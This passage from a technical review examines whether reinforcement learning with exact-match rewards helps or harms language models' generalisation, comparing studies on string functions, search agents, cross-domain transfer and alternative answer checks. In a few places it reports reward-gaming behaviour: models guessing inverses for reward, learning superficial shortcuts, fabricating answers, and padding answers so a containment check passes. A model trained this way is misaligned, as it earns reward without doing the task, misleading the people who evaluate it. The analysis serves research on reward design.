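Pang and Wang offer a theory of why one-solution questions encourage derivation. Let $p(s_t)$ be the chance that the current model will finish with a correct answer, given the question and the text $s_t$ it has written so far. Writing one more token changes this chance by

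$$\Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t).$$

At the end of the response, the chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is the same as the reward $R$. The changes along the way therefore add up to the difference between the reward and the starting chance:

$$R - p(s_0) = \sum_t \Delta p_t.$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it cannot identify the good steps within a single response. But over many responses, a token that tends to raise the chance of success appears more often in successful ones. Pang and Wang prove that, for large groups, the average GRPO update credits each token in proportion to $\Delta p_t$, the change it makes in the chance of success, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. An outcome reward can therefore favour useful steps without a process reward.

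They then measure the difficulty of a question in bits. If $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers and $|\mathcal{Y}^*|$ the number of correct ones, the model needs

$$D = \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^*|}$$

bits of information to find a correct answer. For "424331344", $D$ is about 21. Each digit of the output that the model works backwards from supplies about 2.3 bits, so nine such steps are enough. A failed guess rules out one string in ten billion. Derivation can therefore cope with longer targets within the length limit, and enumeration cannot.

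Guessing succeeds more often on easy questions with many solutions. Another of the functions takes the differences between neighbouring digits, and 16 of the 100 two-digit strings give the output "22", so a random guess would succeed 16 times in 100. If only one string worked, it would succeed once in 100. Guessing earns less reward on questions with one solution, so using them widens the gap between the two methods.

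The theory predicts that other ways of penalising inefficient search will also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang tested this by cutting the length limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and, separately, by forbidding certain digits in the answer. Both changes increased derivation, but neither matched Mixed's overall accuracy.

This is a plausible account of what happens in training, but it has two gaps. Credit depends on the change in probability, not the number of bits. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% supplies 3.3 bits and receives a credit of 0.009, while a step from 50% to 100% supplies one bit and receives 0.5. More importantly, the proof covers only the questions used in training. Mono had already learned to favor derivation on those questions under the same kind of reward, and the proof does not explain why it used derivation less on harder ones.

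Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict which method a model would use from its internal activations. At the very start of Mono's reasoning, before the model had analysed the function, the classifier already predicted the method better than the function and test set alone would allow, whereas for Mixed it did so only after the analysis. Mono may have been settling on a method by default, although a correlation cannot establish that.

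### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much better transfer in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, whose string functions inspired Pang and Wang's task. Their model had to work out what functions output for a given input. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each of 25 functions does, under meaningless names such as "func_16". They then hid the definitions and trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether the output string was correct. Each question has a single correct string, so this is close to an exact-match reward. The test questions combined functions that the reinforcement learning had not used.

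| Training after the functions were learned | One function (%) | Two nested functions (%) | Three nested functions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | below 25 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | 27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved about 5% of questions with three nested functions and 1% of those with four. Training on pairs raised these scores to around 30% and 15%, although the model had never trained on deeper nesting. It also stopped ignoring all but one of the functions, which had been one of its most common errors. Most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

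Reinforcement learning on string problems also helped with a different task, Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues gave a model basic Countdown skills by supervised fine-tuning, and it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string problems alone, including ones with pairs of functions, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

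In practice, these gains come from more than making likely answers likelier. With five nested functions, the trained model led the earlier one by 4 points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. If training had only made correct answers that the earlier model could already produce more likely, the lead should have shrunk as attempts increased. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result for a small model that rewrites symbols. Rewarded only for its final answer, it learned to solve held-out problems that the earlier model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

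Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested a strict exact-match reward on four benchmarks. In each, a model translates sentences into a formal notation, and the test sentences combine familiar parts in new ways. In SCAN, for example, "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Fu and Liu compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO under two rewards: exact match, and a reward that gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure.

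Exact match beat supervised fine-tuning in all 16 comparisons across two models and eight test sets, by an average of 2.5 points. The partial-credit reward beat exact match in only seven of the 16. On the SCAN test with longer commands, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 18.5% with exact match and 23.4% with partial credit. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored slightly higher with exact match than with partial credit.

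Fu and Liu do not compare their models with untrained ones, and all the GRPO models had supervised fine-tuning first, so the results show only that reinforcement learning added something. The gain looks like the concentration that Ni and colleagues described. When Llama had ten attempts per question on the longer SCAN commands, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with the exact-match reward both scored 23.8%. The supervised model could already produce the correct answers within ten attempts, and GRPO made them more likely to come first. Supervised fine-tuning also seems to have taught more surface patterns than GRPO did. On the two benchmarks where Fu and Liu checked, the supervised models' wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data.

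### The claim that reinforcement learning generalises

Much of the optimism about transfer goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that used four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT.

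| Test with changed rules, text version | Start (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation, accuracy per step | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning made performance worse here, but reinforcement learning did not. The same was true when the model was given images instead of text, and when the cards changed colour or the routes moved to new cities.

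The gain in the card game was small, however, and it depended on the checker giving the model feedback after each attempt and letting it revise its answer, which most exact-match training does not do. The score on the changed rules rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning also failed without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and it could not restore out-of-domain performance when the starting checkpoint had been fine-tuned too much.

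Later work has mostly challenged the title's claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* found that supervised fine-tuning generalises much better when it uses as many correct responses as reinforcement learning does. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, performance in other domains can fall early in supervised fine-tuning and then recover, so short runs make the method look worse than it is. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed training examples that were too hard, and supervised fine-tuning then overtook reinforcement learning on out-of-domain tests. These results weaken the contrast between the methods, but they do not show that reinforcement learning harms transfer.

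### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison.

| Study | What the reward accepted | Out-of-domain test | Comparison score (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and Wang | Any input that works | Length Change | None stated | 6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | The one correct output | Three nested functions | 5, before training | about 30 |
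| Fu and Liu, Llama | An exact match | Longer SCAN commands | 11.9, supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 |
| Chu and colleagues | Any equation that works | New card values | 11.5, before training | 15.0 |

Scores in both experiments drop steeply as the questions get further from training, but the researchers judge them against different baselines. Yuan and colleagues count about 30% as a success because the model started at 5%, while Pang and Wang count 6% as a collapse because the in-domain score was about 91%. By Pang and Wang's standard, Yuan and colleagues' model also does badly, falling from 64% on pairs to 15% on four nested functions.

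The training algorithm explains little of the difference between those two studies, because both used 16 responses per question, 16 questions per update and the same learning rate, and neither penalised drift from the starting model. String matching does not explain the difference either. The two studies with the strictest rewards found improvement, while the worst failure occurred with a checker that accepted any valid answer.

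The results are better explained by whether the training questions required the ability being tested. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training on single functions barely improved performance on nested ones, while training on pairs helped with deeper nesting. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same limit in mathematics. Models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chained pairs of mathematics problems. The model scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems.

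The model must also sometimes succeed at the start, or there is nothing to reinforce. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on four nested string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. After supervised practice on combining functions had brought accuracy to about 40%, reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. *Select and Improve* (2026) goes further than Yuan and colleagues, finding that in its arithmetic tasks, reinforcement learning on chained problems did nothing unless the earlier supervised fine-tuning had included some chained examples.

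Shortcuts probably matter too. A model that inverts a function with many solutions can sometimes earn a reward by guessing, but a model that runs a function forwards is unlikely to guess the output. Pang and Wang's results with one-solution questions support this. However, a unique answer does not always prevent shortcuts. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* trained models to schedule activities and find the longest increasing subsequence, using examples with exactly one best solution. Scores rose under several rewards, often because the models had learned superficial rules of thumb.

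Models can generalize to some shifts and fail on others within a single task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and sorted the solutions by the structure of the expression. The models handled more numbers than they had trained on, as well as unseen structures. They learned expressions that split the operations evenly before lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right-hand side, even when the depth was the same. An average over all Countdown puzzles would hide or exaggerate this weakness, depending on how many such expressions the test contained.

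## Trained models tested on other datasets and other domains

When researchers train language models on ordinary questions and test them on other data, the gains usually shrink as the test gets further from the training data. Some scores fall below those of the base model, especially when the test covers a different subject or kind of task. Many of these studies used outcome rewards other than exact match, so only part of the evidence applies directly to exact match.

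### Search agents on other question sets

The mildest shift is from one set of factual questions to another. Jin and colleagues compared *Search-R1*, which they trained with an exact-match reward, to five untrained methods. These included answering from memory, answering after a single search (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and Search-o1, which uses only instructions to make the model issue its own searches. For each dataset, the table shows the best score from an untrained method and the score after training, using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

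| Dataset | 7B, best untrained (%) | 7B, trained (%) | 3B, best untrained (%) | 3B, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (in-domain) | 34.9 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| HotpotQA (in-domain) | 29.9 | 37.0 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| PopQA | 39.2 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0 | 41.4 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| MuSiQue | 7.2 | 14.6 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
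| Bamboogle | 29.6 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 26.4 |

The 7B model beat every untrained method on all five out-of-domain datasets. Its gains depended more on the number of hops in the questions than on whether it had trained on the dataset. It gained between 0.5 and 4.4 points on the three single-hop datasets and between 7.1 and 16.4 points on the four multi-hop ones. Training seems mainly to have taught it to chain searches together, a skill that carried over to datasets it had not trained on.

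The 3B model scored below the best untrained method on PopQA and Bamboogle, and also on Natural Questions, which it had trained on. The gap on Bamboogle is about seven of 125 questions.

After training, a 3B model that had not been instruction-tuned beat RAG by a wide margin on single-hop questions, but scored only 8.8% on Bamboogle and 4.9% on MuSiQue, two multi-hop datasets where RAG scored 8.0% and 4.7%. These scores are consistent with the model having learned to search once and then answer. The reward cannot be the whole explanation, because the corresponding 7B model scored 43.2% and 19.6% on the same two datasets after the same training.

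The choice of algorithm also affected the results. All the scores above come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is older than GRPO and uses a second network to estimate the baseline. When Jin and colleagues used GRPO on the 7B model without instruction tuning, with the same reward and training questions, it scored 56.0% on TriviaQA instead of 63.8%, which put it below RAG.

None of the untrained methods searches in exactly the same way as the trained model, so a score below one of theirs does not prove that training did harm. Jin and colleagues also trained models on the same questions without a search engine, which allows a closer comparison. The instruction-tuned 7B model trained this way beat the untrained model answering from memory on all seven datasets, by an average of 9.5 points in-domain and 8.9 points out of domain. *Search-R1* therefore gives little sign of degradation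 under near shifts, but it cannot show whether another reward would have transferred better.

The choice of training questions can make a large difference even when the reward stays fixed. In *ORBIT*, Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the exact-match reward from *Search-R1*, once on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and once on an equal mixture of those two datasets and a new one. The new dataset, also called ORBIT, has about 20,000 synthetic questions that typically take four or five steps to answer. One question gives a string of clues to a 2017 animated film and asks for its running time. The reference answer is "86 minutes".

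Adding ORBIT raised the average score on the five usual out-of-domain datasets from 41.6% to 51.5%. On FRAMES, a harder multi-hop test, the score rose from 14.7% to 24.2%. Scores on the two in-domain datasets rose less, by about 7 points on average. More hard questions did not always help. A mixture of four parts ORBIT, one part Natural Questions and two parts HotpotQA scored only 19.1% on FRAMES.

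Thakur and colleagues do not report scores for the untrained model under the same conditions, so their results show only that one way of training did worse than another. The first model scored 14.7% on FRAMES, but a model trained with the same exact-match reward on different questions scored almost 10 points higher, so the reward alone does not explain the low score.

### From one subject to another

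In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger shift, between mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. They first compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy out of domain, and the median change was −2.5 points, so a few extreme cases do not fully explain the fall.

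The size of the average loss is much less certain. Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, which was trained on programming, lost an average of 23.31 points on out-of-domain benchmarks, even though it improved on six of the nine. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, so the average was dominated by LegalBench, a very large set of legal questions on which the model fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. In a separate comparison of model sizes in the same paper, they report the loss as 38.80 points and do not explain the difference.

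Other drops in score look too large to be explained by lost knowledge. Skywork-o1, trained on mathematics and code, dropped from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the drop probably comes from answers that the scoring program could not parse.

Eight of the 18 models also lost accuracy in the domains they had trained on. The comparison covers everything the developers did between the earlier model and the published one, and they used different rewards, data and algorithms. It therefore shows that the published models got worse on average, but not that reinforcement learning, let alone exact-match rewards, was the cause.

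To isolate the effect of training, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, code or knowledge). Only the knowledge run used string matching. The mathematics run rewarded any equivalent answer, and the code run rewarded programs that passed all their tests. The table gives scores on seven of the 16 benchmarks.

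| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After mathematics (%) | After code (%) | After knowledge, string match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
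| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The mathematics and code runs both lost accuracy out of domain by a statistically significant margin. The string-match run improved significantly on mathematics and showed no clear change on code, although its HumanEval score fell by 6.1 points.

The model trained with the string-match reward got significantly worse in its own domain, mostly because its FinBench score fell by 10.6 points. Hu and colleagues count FinBench as in-domain because it tests knowledge, but it is a different dataset from the one used in training. Researchers who work on search agents would call it out-of-domain, so by their definition the model got worse out of domain after exact-match training.

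All three runs lost accuracy on FinBench, whatever their reward. In the mathematics run, eight of the 12 out-of-domain benchmarks improved, but the weighted average fell by 1.81 points, mostly because of FinBench. The string-match run lost the most on FinBench, but it also used different training questions, so its larger loss may come from the questions, the reward or both.

Transfer between mathematics and code was better. Among the published models, those trained only on mathematics gained an average of 4.77 points on code, and those trained only on code gained an average of 15.44 points on mathematics. Most of the gain on mathematics came from one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B. In the controlled runs, mathematics training raised most of the code scores, while code training lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points.

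Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to how similar the reasoning is across domains. They had a language model label each step in sample solutions by type, such as planning, calculation or checking, then measured how much the mix of types differed between domains. Mathematics and code were closest, with a divergence of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge and 0.69 for code and knowledge. This fits the good transfer from mathematics to code. But the divergence between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge helped with mathematics while training on mathematics did not help with knowledge.

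Longer training widened the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results. Across checkpoints from mathematics training, the out-of-domain change went from −0.31 points after 100 updates to −1.47 after 1,200, while the in-domain gain grew from 1.74 to 4.72. Hu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. The loss is small, though, and did not occur with every base model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the same mathematics problems, gained 6.47 points in domain and 1.41 out of domain.

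### Subjects in which scores held or rose

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on school mathematics slightly improved a model's performance in science and programming. They mainly studied a technical fault that arises because developers often use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. They trained Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat on GSM8K both without correcting this fault and with various corrections. The reward accepted any mathematically equivalent answer.

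When the model was trained without a correction, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.50% to 61.21%. Its pooled accuracy on 5,489 out-of-domain questions about science and programming rose less, from 53.49% to 55.12%, and every corrected version also finished above the starting score. Some of this out-of-domain gain could come from learning how to present an answer, since both the training prompts and the multiple-choice prompts asked the model to put its final answer in a box.

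The uncorrected model transferred better to science questions than to harder mathematics, so similarity of subject did not predict which scores would rise. It improved by 5.3 points on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, but by only 0.1 points on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it fell from 4.90% to 4.40%.

The same experiment shows how much chance can affect an out-of-domain score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model started at 72.61%. Two of the corrected versions averaged 67.49% and 69.77% over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 5.67 and 6.27 points. Most of the other versions stayed within a point of the starting score. The reward was the same throughout, so a five-point fall in a single run could easily come from the seed or from numerical details of the software. This is a good reason for caution about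 the runs in *Breaking Barriers*, because its significance tests account for the limited number of questions but not for differences between repeated training runs.

In biology, reinforcement learning helped most out of domain. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models on three tasks: tracing how a DNA variant leads to disease, choosing a drug target from gene-activity data, and predicting what a protein does. For the out-of-domain tests, they held back whole networks of molecular pathways, one disease (the liver cancer hepatoblastoma) and two species.

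Supervised fine-tuning came first, and it soon made the models too specialised. On the DNA task, Qwen3-1.7B's in-domain accuracy rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to about 90% after 16. Its out-of-domain accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell back to about 68% by the 32nd.

Applying reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned models improved both kinds of score. Out-of-domain accuracy on the DNA task rose by about 5 points. On the protein task, the larger model gained about 0.08 on $F_{\max}$, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances the share of predicted functions that are correct against the share of correct functions the model finds. That gain is the difference between the first reinforcement-learning checkpoint and the best one, and picking the best checkpoint afterward makes it somewhat larger than it would be in practice.

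Part of the improvement may be recovery of out-of-domain performance lost during fine-tuning. Fesser and colleagues started reinforcement learning on the DNA task from a Qwen3-1.7B model that had made eight passes through the data, by which point its out-of-domain performance had already peaked. Because the comparison starts from fine-tuned models, it also does not measure the change from the original Qwen3 models. The reinforcement-learning results show none of the three kinds of poor generalisation. They offer little evidence about exact match, because the rewards were specific to each task and the main comparisons varied the amount of training.

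### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent in a new environment faces new rules and allowed actions as well as new questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The most relevant environment here is SearchQA, where agents answer questions using a search engine. The reward is 0 or 1, and they describe their scoring as exact matching against the reference. The table shows the results for agents trained on SearchQA.

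| Test environment | 3B, before → after (%) | 7B, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (in-domain) | 23.66 → 41.78 | 31.19 → 46.12 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 15.30 → 22.97 | 28.59 → 47.07 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 61.83 → 65.72 | 67.00 → 80.33 |
| TextCraft (crafting items, as in Minecraft) | 14.50 → 22.75 | 33.63 → 35.25 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 13.19 → 12.13 | 26.56 → 16.75 |

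Training on SearchQA helped in three of the four new environments. The 7B agent gained more on WebShop than on SearchQA. Xi and colleagues give a plausible reason: the untrained agent often pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Both agents got worse at ALFWorld, but across the four new environments the 3B agent gained an average of 4.69 points and the 7B agent gained 5.91.

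The agents also did better on harder questions from the same environment. A 7B agent trained only on easy SearchQA questions improved from 10.4% to 21.1% on hard ones.

Xi and colleagues also looked for guessing, which an exact-match reward might encourage. They had a language model sort the agents' failures by type. It classed 23.8% of failures on SearchQA as guessing or fabrication for agents trained on SearchQA, and 21.2% for agents trained elsewhere. The difference is small, so training on SearchQA does not seem to have made guessing much more common among the failures. However, these shares don't include correct answers that the agents reached by guessing.

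Averaged across all five training environments, the 3B agents gained 51 points in-domain and the 7B agents gained 41, but both gained only a little over 3 points out of domain. Of the 40 out-of-domain scores, 12 fell below the starting score. The worst case was a 7B agent trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.59% to 10.25%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list. The abstract of the conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, replaces the earlier abstract's description of the transfer as "weaker" with "unstable", which fits the results better.

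Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found much more degradation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time, with a reward for completing the task, and tested it in others. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the agent scored lower after training than before. For example, one version dropped from 34.4% to 15.2% on WebShop after training on ALFWorld, while Xi and colleagues' 7B agent gained 5.7 points on WebShop after training on ALFWorld.

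The starting points probably explain part of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues needed agents with some ability in every environment they measured, so they first trained the model on WebShop for 20 reinforcement learning updates. The later drop in its WebShop score is therefore partly the loss of a recently learned skill. This does not explain every loss, because further WebShop training also lowered the ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%, and the model had not trained on ALFWorld.

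Other experiments by Liu and colleagues support causes unrelated to answer matching. Transfer improved when they added irrelevant details to the descriptions the agent read during training. Letting the agent reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance elsewhere. Agents generally transferred better when they were trained in environments with longer descriptions and more complex plans.

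### Exact-match runs that fell below the base model

At least four training runs, in three studies, combined an exact-match reward with an out-of-domain score below the base model's:

- The pilot run by Cheng, Dai and Sun, on AIME 2026.
- The knowledge run by Hu and colleagues, on HumanEval. FinBench is a second case if a different dataset is enough to count as out-of-domain.
- The 7B SearchQA agent trained by Xi and colleagues, on ALFWorld.
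- Their 3B SearchQA agent, also on ALFWorld.

This count leaves out the *Search-R1* scores that were lower than those of an untrained method, because the two methods searched in different ways.

Four runs show that exact-match rewards and out-of-domain failure can occur together, but not that they usually do. The fall on AIME 2026 mostly disappeared in a later run with the same reward. The fall on HumanEval is ten problems out of 164, and the 3B agent's loss on ALFWorld is about one point. The 7B agent's loss of nearly 10 points is harder to dismiss, but the reward is not the only possible explanation. Xi and colleagues ended each SearchQA attempt after five turns during training but allowed 30 for ALFWorld, so the agent may have learned to finish too early. Agents trained with other rewards also got worse at ALFWorld. The 3B agent trained on BabyAI, which gives partial credit along the way,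 fell from 13.19% to 4.50%.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xi and colleagues trained a second model with the same starting point and training questions but a different reward, so we can't tell from their results whether exact match caused any of these losses.

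## Experiments that change the answer check

The most direct test of whether exact matching harms generalisation is to train the same base model on the same questions and change only the rule for judging the final answer. Several studies come close to this. More tolerant checks usually improve scores, but often by as much in-domain as out of domain, and some cause new problems.

### How different checks score one answer

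Take the Gettysburg question again, with "1863" as the reference. A containment check, also called cover exact match, accepts any answer that includes the reference string. Other checks count shared words. If the answer has $P$ words, the reference has $R$ words and they share $I$ words, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{I}{P}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2I}{P+R}.$$

A language model can also act as the judge. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to accept answers more specific than the reference if the added details are true, and to reject answers that contradict the reference. The last column assumes the judge applies these instructions correctly.

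| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Precision | Token F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| November 1863 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| July 1863 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1862 or 1863 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

Containment checks and word counts give the same score to an answer with the right month and one with the wrong month. Only the judge can score them differently, and it needs the correct date of Lincoln's speech to do so.

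Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the probabilities of the model in training instead of a separate judge. The model writes $M$ pieces of reasoning $s_1, \ldots, s_M$ for a question $q$. If $\pi(a \mid s_j, q)$ is the probability that it would give answer $a$ after reasoning $s_j$, the reward for $a$ with reference $a^*$ is

$$\rho(a,a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid s_j,q)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j,q)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid s_j,q)}.$$

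An answer therefore scores well if the reasoning that tends to produce it also tends to produce the reference. Suppose the reference is "1863". After two of four pieces of reasoning, the model would write "1863" with probability 0.6 and "November 1863" with probability 0.4. After the other two, it would always write "1865". Then "1863" and "November 1863" both score 0.6, and "1865" scores 0.

The model's average reward in this example is 0.3, the same as its chance of an exact match. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two are always equal, so maximising one should also maximise the other. But the training update treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores how it depends on the model. It therefore reinforces "November 1863" as well as "1863", whereas exact match would reinforce only "1863".

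The same mechanism can reward mistakes. One training question asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, but the incorrect answer 13 still received 0.313.

### Containment, shared words and padded answers

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained search agents from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with three rewards. The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, so the Bamboogle benchmark was out-of-domain. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, then the percentage that contained it.

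| Reward | HotpotQA (in-domain) | 2WikiMultihopQA (in-domain) | Bamboogle (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 / 62.0 | 29.0 / 29.0 | 24.8 / 28.0 |
| Containment | 53.4 / 65.0 | 51.8 / 59.2 | 46.4 / 54.4 |
| Token F1 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 55.4 / 63.6 | 45.6 / 52.8 |

Training with an exact-match reward led to very low scores on Bamboogle and almost equally low scores on 2WikiMultihopQA. Because 2WikiMultihopQA was in the training data, overfitting to the training datasets cannot explain the low scores there. Correct answers rejected for having extra words cannot explain them either, because no more answers contained the reference than matched it exactly. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict for open-ended questions, and report that it led to shorter responses during training.

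The strictness of the check probably doesn't fully explain the collapse in *R1-Searcher*. In *Search-R1*, Jin and colleagues trained the same base model with exact match, and it reached 43.2% on Bamboogle, though they used different training questions and a different algorithm. The collapse may have been specific to the set-up in *R1-Searcher* or to one unlucky run.

The comparison between exact match and containment best isolates the effect of the answer check of the three, because both rewards gave +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The F1 reward was the F1 score, from 0 to 1, so it also changed the size of the reward relative to the formatting penalty.

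The model trained with containment often wrote long answers that included the right one along with extraneous information. On HotpotQA, 65.0% of its answers contained the reference but only 53.4% matched it, a gap of 11.6 points, compared with 7.4 points for the model trained with F1. On Bamboogle, containment led F1 by only one or two questions.

More tolerant checks can also fail on the kind of question used in training. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and college exam questions with free-form reference answers. The mathematics references averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on school level. One of the rewards was Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. With the REINFORCE algorithm, this reward lowered in-domain mathematics accuracy from 43.4% to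 41.7%, while a containment reward raised it to 57.2%.

With the containment check, accuracy on the college exams fell from 26.2% with 20,000 training questions to 16.9% with 100,000, barely above the untrained model's 15.0%. With a learned verifier, a second network that judges answers, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% over the same range. Long training can therefore give poor results even without an exact-match reward or a change of domain.

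### One reward or two in TRIO

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, argue that training with a single reward makes a model prone to overfitting. They built a search system from three separately trained models. One writes queries, another decides when the evidence is sufficient, and the third answers. They trained the answering model with GRPO in two stages, with these rewards:

$$R_1 = \mathrm{EM} + \alpha\,\mathrm{precision} + L, \qquad R_2 = \mathrm{EM} + \alpha\,\mathrm{F1} + L.$$

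EM is the exact-match score, $\alpha$ is a tuned weight, and $L$ is −1 if the answer exceeds a length limit and 0 otherwise. The first stage used the top three passages for each search query and the second used the top five.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained an answering model with $R_2$ alone. It scored 5.9% lower on average on two in-domain datasets and 17.03% lower on two out-of-domain ones, even though it earned more reward over the last 264 training steps. They interpret this as overfitting.

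The comparison cannot show that exact match is to blame, because both designs use it throughout. The single-reward model skipped the full method's first stage, which rewarded precision instead of F1 and supplied fewer passages, so the full method's advantage could come from the reward or from starting with shorter, easier inputs. Ren and colleagues say that both versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not how many passages the single-reward model received or whether the two trained for equally long.

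The higher training reward also has a simpler explanation. The first stage took 72% of the computing time spent on the answering model, so the two-stage model started optimising $R_2$ late. If the single-reward run was about as long overall, it trained on $R_2$ for much longer and should have scored higher on it, whether or not it overfitted.

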